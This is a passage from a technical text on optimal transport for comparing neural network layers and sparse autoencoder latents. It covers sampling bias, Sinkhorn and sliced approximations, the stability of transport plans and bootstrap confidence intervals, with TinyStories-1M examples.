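| Fair and biased | 10 | about 34 |

Subtracting the average of the two baselines from the last row leaves about 1 bit instead of 10. The ranking also fails. A fair bit differs from any independent bit half the time, however biased the other bit is, so another fair sample and the biased sample appear equally close to the fair sample. Sampling error therefore does not cancel when we rank candidates, because it also depends on how spread out each candidate is.

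Comparing one bit at a time works much better here. Summing the differences in how often each bit is on gives about 10 for different sources and about 2 for two fair samples. This gives the right answer because the bits are independent. If the bits were dependent, the sum would be only a lower bound, as with P, Q and R.

### Noisy costs have the opposite effect

The rate $N^{-1/d}$ doesn't apply when we compare all the neurons in two layers, because we observe every neuron. We sample the inputs instead, and these determine the costs. Errors in the costs tend to make the distance too small, because the solver picks pairs whose estimated costs happen to be low.

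For example, if two layers each have 1,000 units and the layers are unrelated, the correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other, measured on 1,000 inputs, typically differs from zero by about 0.03. The highest of a unit's 1,000 correlations with the other layer is about 3.2 times that, so matched units would have a correlation of roughly 0.1 by chance.

The remedy is to fit the transport plan on half of the inputs and compute its cost on the other half. If the masses are fixed and each cost is an average over inputs, the cost on the first half is too low on average. The cost on the second half is too high on average, because a plan fitted to noisy data can't have a lower true cost than the best plan. The two averages bracket the true value.

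### Exact, entropic and sliced transport

Three methods of computation are common:

| Method | Work for $N$ items on each side | Error it adds | Ground costs it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear programming | about $N^3$ | none | any finite cost matrix |
| Sinkhorn's algorithm | about $N^2$ per iteration | cost too high, plan blurred | any finite cost matrix |
| Sliced transport | about $N\log N$ per line | a different, smaller distance | Euclidean distance between vectors |

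Increasing the number of items tenfold increases the work by a factor of roughly 1,000 for an exact solver and 100 for each Sinkhorn iteration. Layers with a few thousand units are small enough for an exact solver, so there is little reason to approximate. Both methods also need the full cost matrix, and computing it can be the slowest part. For example, computing edit distances between two sets of 1,000 strings, with 1,000 tokens per string, takes about a trillion steps.

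Sinkhorn's algorithm needs more iterations as the regularization strength $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, and stopping early leaves the marginals wrong. A very small $\varepsilon$ also causes numerical underflow. With a cost of 4 and $\varepsilon=0.005$, for example, a computer rounds the starting entry $e^{-800}$ to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this.

A large $\varepsilon$ blurs the plan by spreading each latent's mass over many partners. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect for their TinyStories-1M autoencoders, which have 64 latents each. The last column gives the number of equally used partners that would spread a latent's mass as widely as the plan does.

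| $\varepsilon$ | Mass that stays on the same latent when an SAE is compared with itself | Effective partners per latent between two SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

The usual correction subtracts the average of the two self-comparison costs. On animal stories at $\varepsilon=0.30$, this lowered the average cost between SAEs from 1.028, which is 49% above the exact cost of 0.691, to 0.643, which is 7% below it. The correction barely changed the difference between animal and family stories for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.30, but removed about 75% of it at $\varepsilon=0.60$.

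Sliced transport avoids the cost matrix. It projects both sets of vectors onto a random line, matches the projections by sorting, and averages the result over many lines. Because each matching problem is one-dimensional, the sampling error of the order-1 version falls as $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of the vectors' dimension.

The sliced distance differs from the full transport distance and can be much smaller. If one set is a copy of the other shifted by a distance of 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the sliced distance of order 2 is only $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$, because a typical line runs almost at right angles to the shift. Each line also has its own matching, so there is no single transport plan that shows which points are partners.

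Ordinary sliced transport projects coordinates onto lines, so it doesn't work with an arbitrary ground metric. For binary codes of length $n$, we can use the bits as coordinates. Any transport plan between the codes is also valid on every line, and its squared cost, averaged over lines, is $1/n$ of its Hamming cost. So $n$ times the squared sliced distance of order 2 is a lower bound on the Hamming transport cost. This doesn't carry over to edit distance, because for some sets of strings no Euclidean vectors reproduce the distances. Representing each string by its row of the distance matrix doesn't help, since the edit distance between two strings equals the largest coordinate difference between their rows, while slicing would use the Euclidean distance.

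### A stable distance with an unstable plan

Small errors in the ground cost change the distance itself only slightly. Cao and colleagues prove that if an approximate cost is within $\eta$ of the intended cost for every pair of items, the minimum transport cost changes by at most $\eta$. This follows because the cost of any plan is an average of pair costs, so it changes by at most $\eta$, and the minimum over plans can't change by more than that.

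The theorem doesn't guarantee that the plan is stable. Suppose each of two dictionaries has two latents of equal mass. Matching them in order costs 1.00 per pair, while the crossed matching costs 1.01. If errors of 0.01 reverse these costs, every latent changes partner, although the minimum cost is still 1.00. A researcher who used the plan to decide which latents correspond would reach the opposite conclusion from almost identical data.

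Entropic regularization reduces the jump. In this example, at $\varepsilon=0.10$ the uncrossed pairs hold 52.5% of the mass before the change and 47.5% after it, which correctly reflects a near tie. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ their share drops from over 99.99% to under 0.01%. More generally, Suvorikova and colleagues prove that if the masses are fixed and no cost changes by more than $\eta$, the mass on any chosen set of entries changes by at most $\eta/\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore improves stability but increases the blurring shown in the table above.

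When each latent is simply matched to its nearest candidate, Cao and colleagues give a margin condition. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the true distances to the best and second-best candidates. If every estimated distance is within $\eta$ of its true value, the best candidate is sure to stay in first place when

$$\Delta>2\eta .$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the best candidate's estimated distance can be too high by $\eta$ while its rival's is too low by $\eta$. With true distances of 0.50 and 0.58, errors of up to 0.03 can't change the match, but errors of 0.05 can. $\eta$ must cover the sum of the sampling error and any error in the ground cost. Doubling every cost doubles both $\Delta$ and $\eta$, so comparing ground metrics fairly requires the ratio $\eta/\Delta$ rather than the raw error.

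This condition doesn't cover a shared plan, where a latent can lose its partner because of a change elsewhere. We can derive a partial equivalent for a one-to-one matching. Swapping partners between two matched pairs involves four costs, so if the swap would raise the true total cost by more than $4\eta$, errors of up to $\eta$ in each cost can't make it appear to lower the total. Longer chains of swaps involve more costs, so they need larger margins.

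### Confidence intervals from resampled documents

Suvorikova and colleagues estimate how much a transport result would vary with a different sample of documents. They hold the trained SAEs fixed, choose which results to report in advance or on separate data, and then use a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many documents as in the original sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
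2. Recompute the masses, the costs and the transport plan from these documents.
3. Repeat this many times, and use the spread of the results to set the intervals.

Every pair of SAEs is compared on the same draw of text, because the distances for different pairs depend on the same text and their errors tend to be correlated.

Step 2 recomputes masses and costs together because both depend on the same averages. A latent's energy sets its mass and also appears in the denominator of its activation cost. If a sample includes many documents on which a latent fires but its counterpart doesn't, the latent's mass and its cost to that counterpart both rise. A latent's contribution to the distance is mass times cost, so 5% errors in each produce an error of about 10% if they move together, about 7% if they are independent and almost none if they move in opposite directions. Resampling the two separately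 would treat the errors as independent and give about 7% even when they are correlated.

To check the method, they simulated documents from a known population and counted how often the intervals contained the true values. The 95% intervals, meant to hold at once for three transport fractions and one cost, contained all four true values in 94.5% to 95.5% of trials, with samples of 64 to 1,024 documents. The average error in the plan halved each time the number of documents quadrupled, which is the $N^{-1/2}$ rate. High dimension doesn't slow convergence in the same way because the set of latents is fixed. With weaker regularization ($\varepsilon=0.04$ instead of 0.20), coverage was 90.5% for 64 documents and 96% for 1,024.

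These intervals don't include differences between training runs. For the topic difference in TinyStories-1M, the standard error from the choice of five seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents. The intervals describe the regularized cost, so they also don't correct for entropic blurring.

Coverage collapsed when rare documents mattered. In another simulation, one document in 200 belonged to a type with a large effect on the results:

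| Documents in the sample | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| 64 | 27.5% |
| 256 | 72.0% |
| 1,024 | 92.5% |
| 4,096 | 93.5% |

Of the 200 samples with 64 documents, 145 contained no document of the rare type, and the intervals failed for all 145. Resampling can't reveal document types missing from the original sample. For the same reason, the 91.5% to 97.0% coverage that Suvorikova and colleagues found by resampling real TinyStories documents is only partly reassuring, since they treated the collected stories as the whole population. A sample needs about 600 documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of a type that makes up 0.5% of the text.
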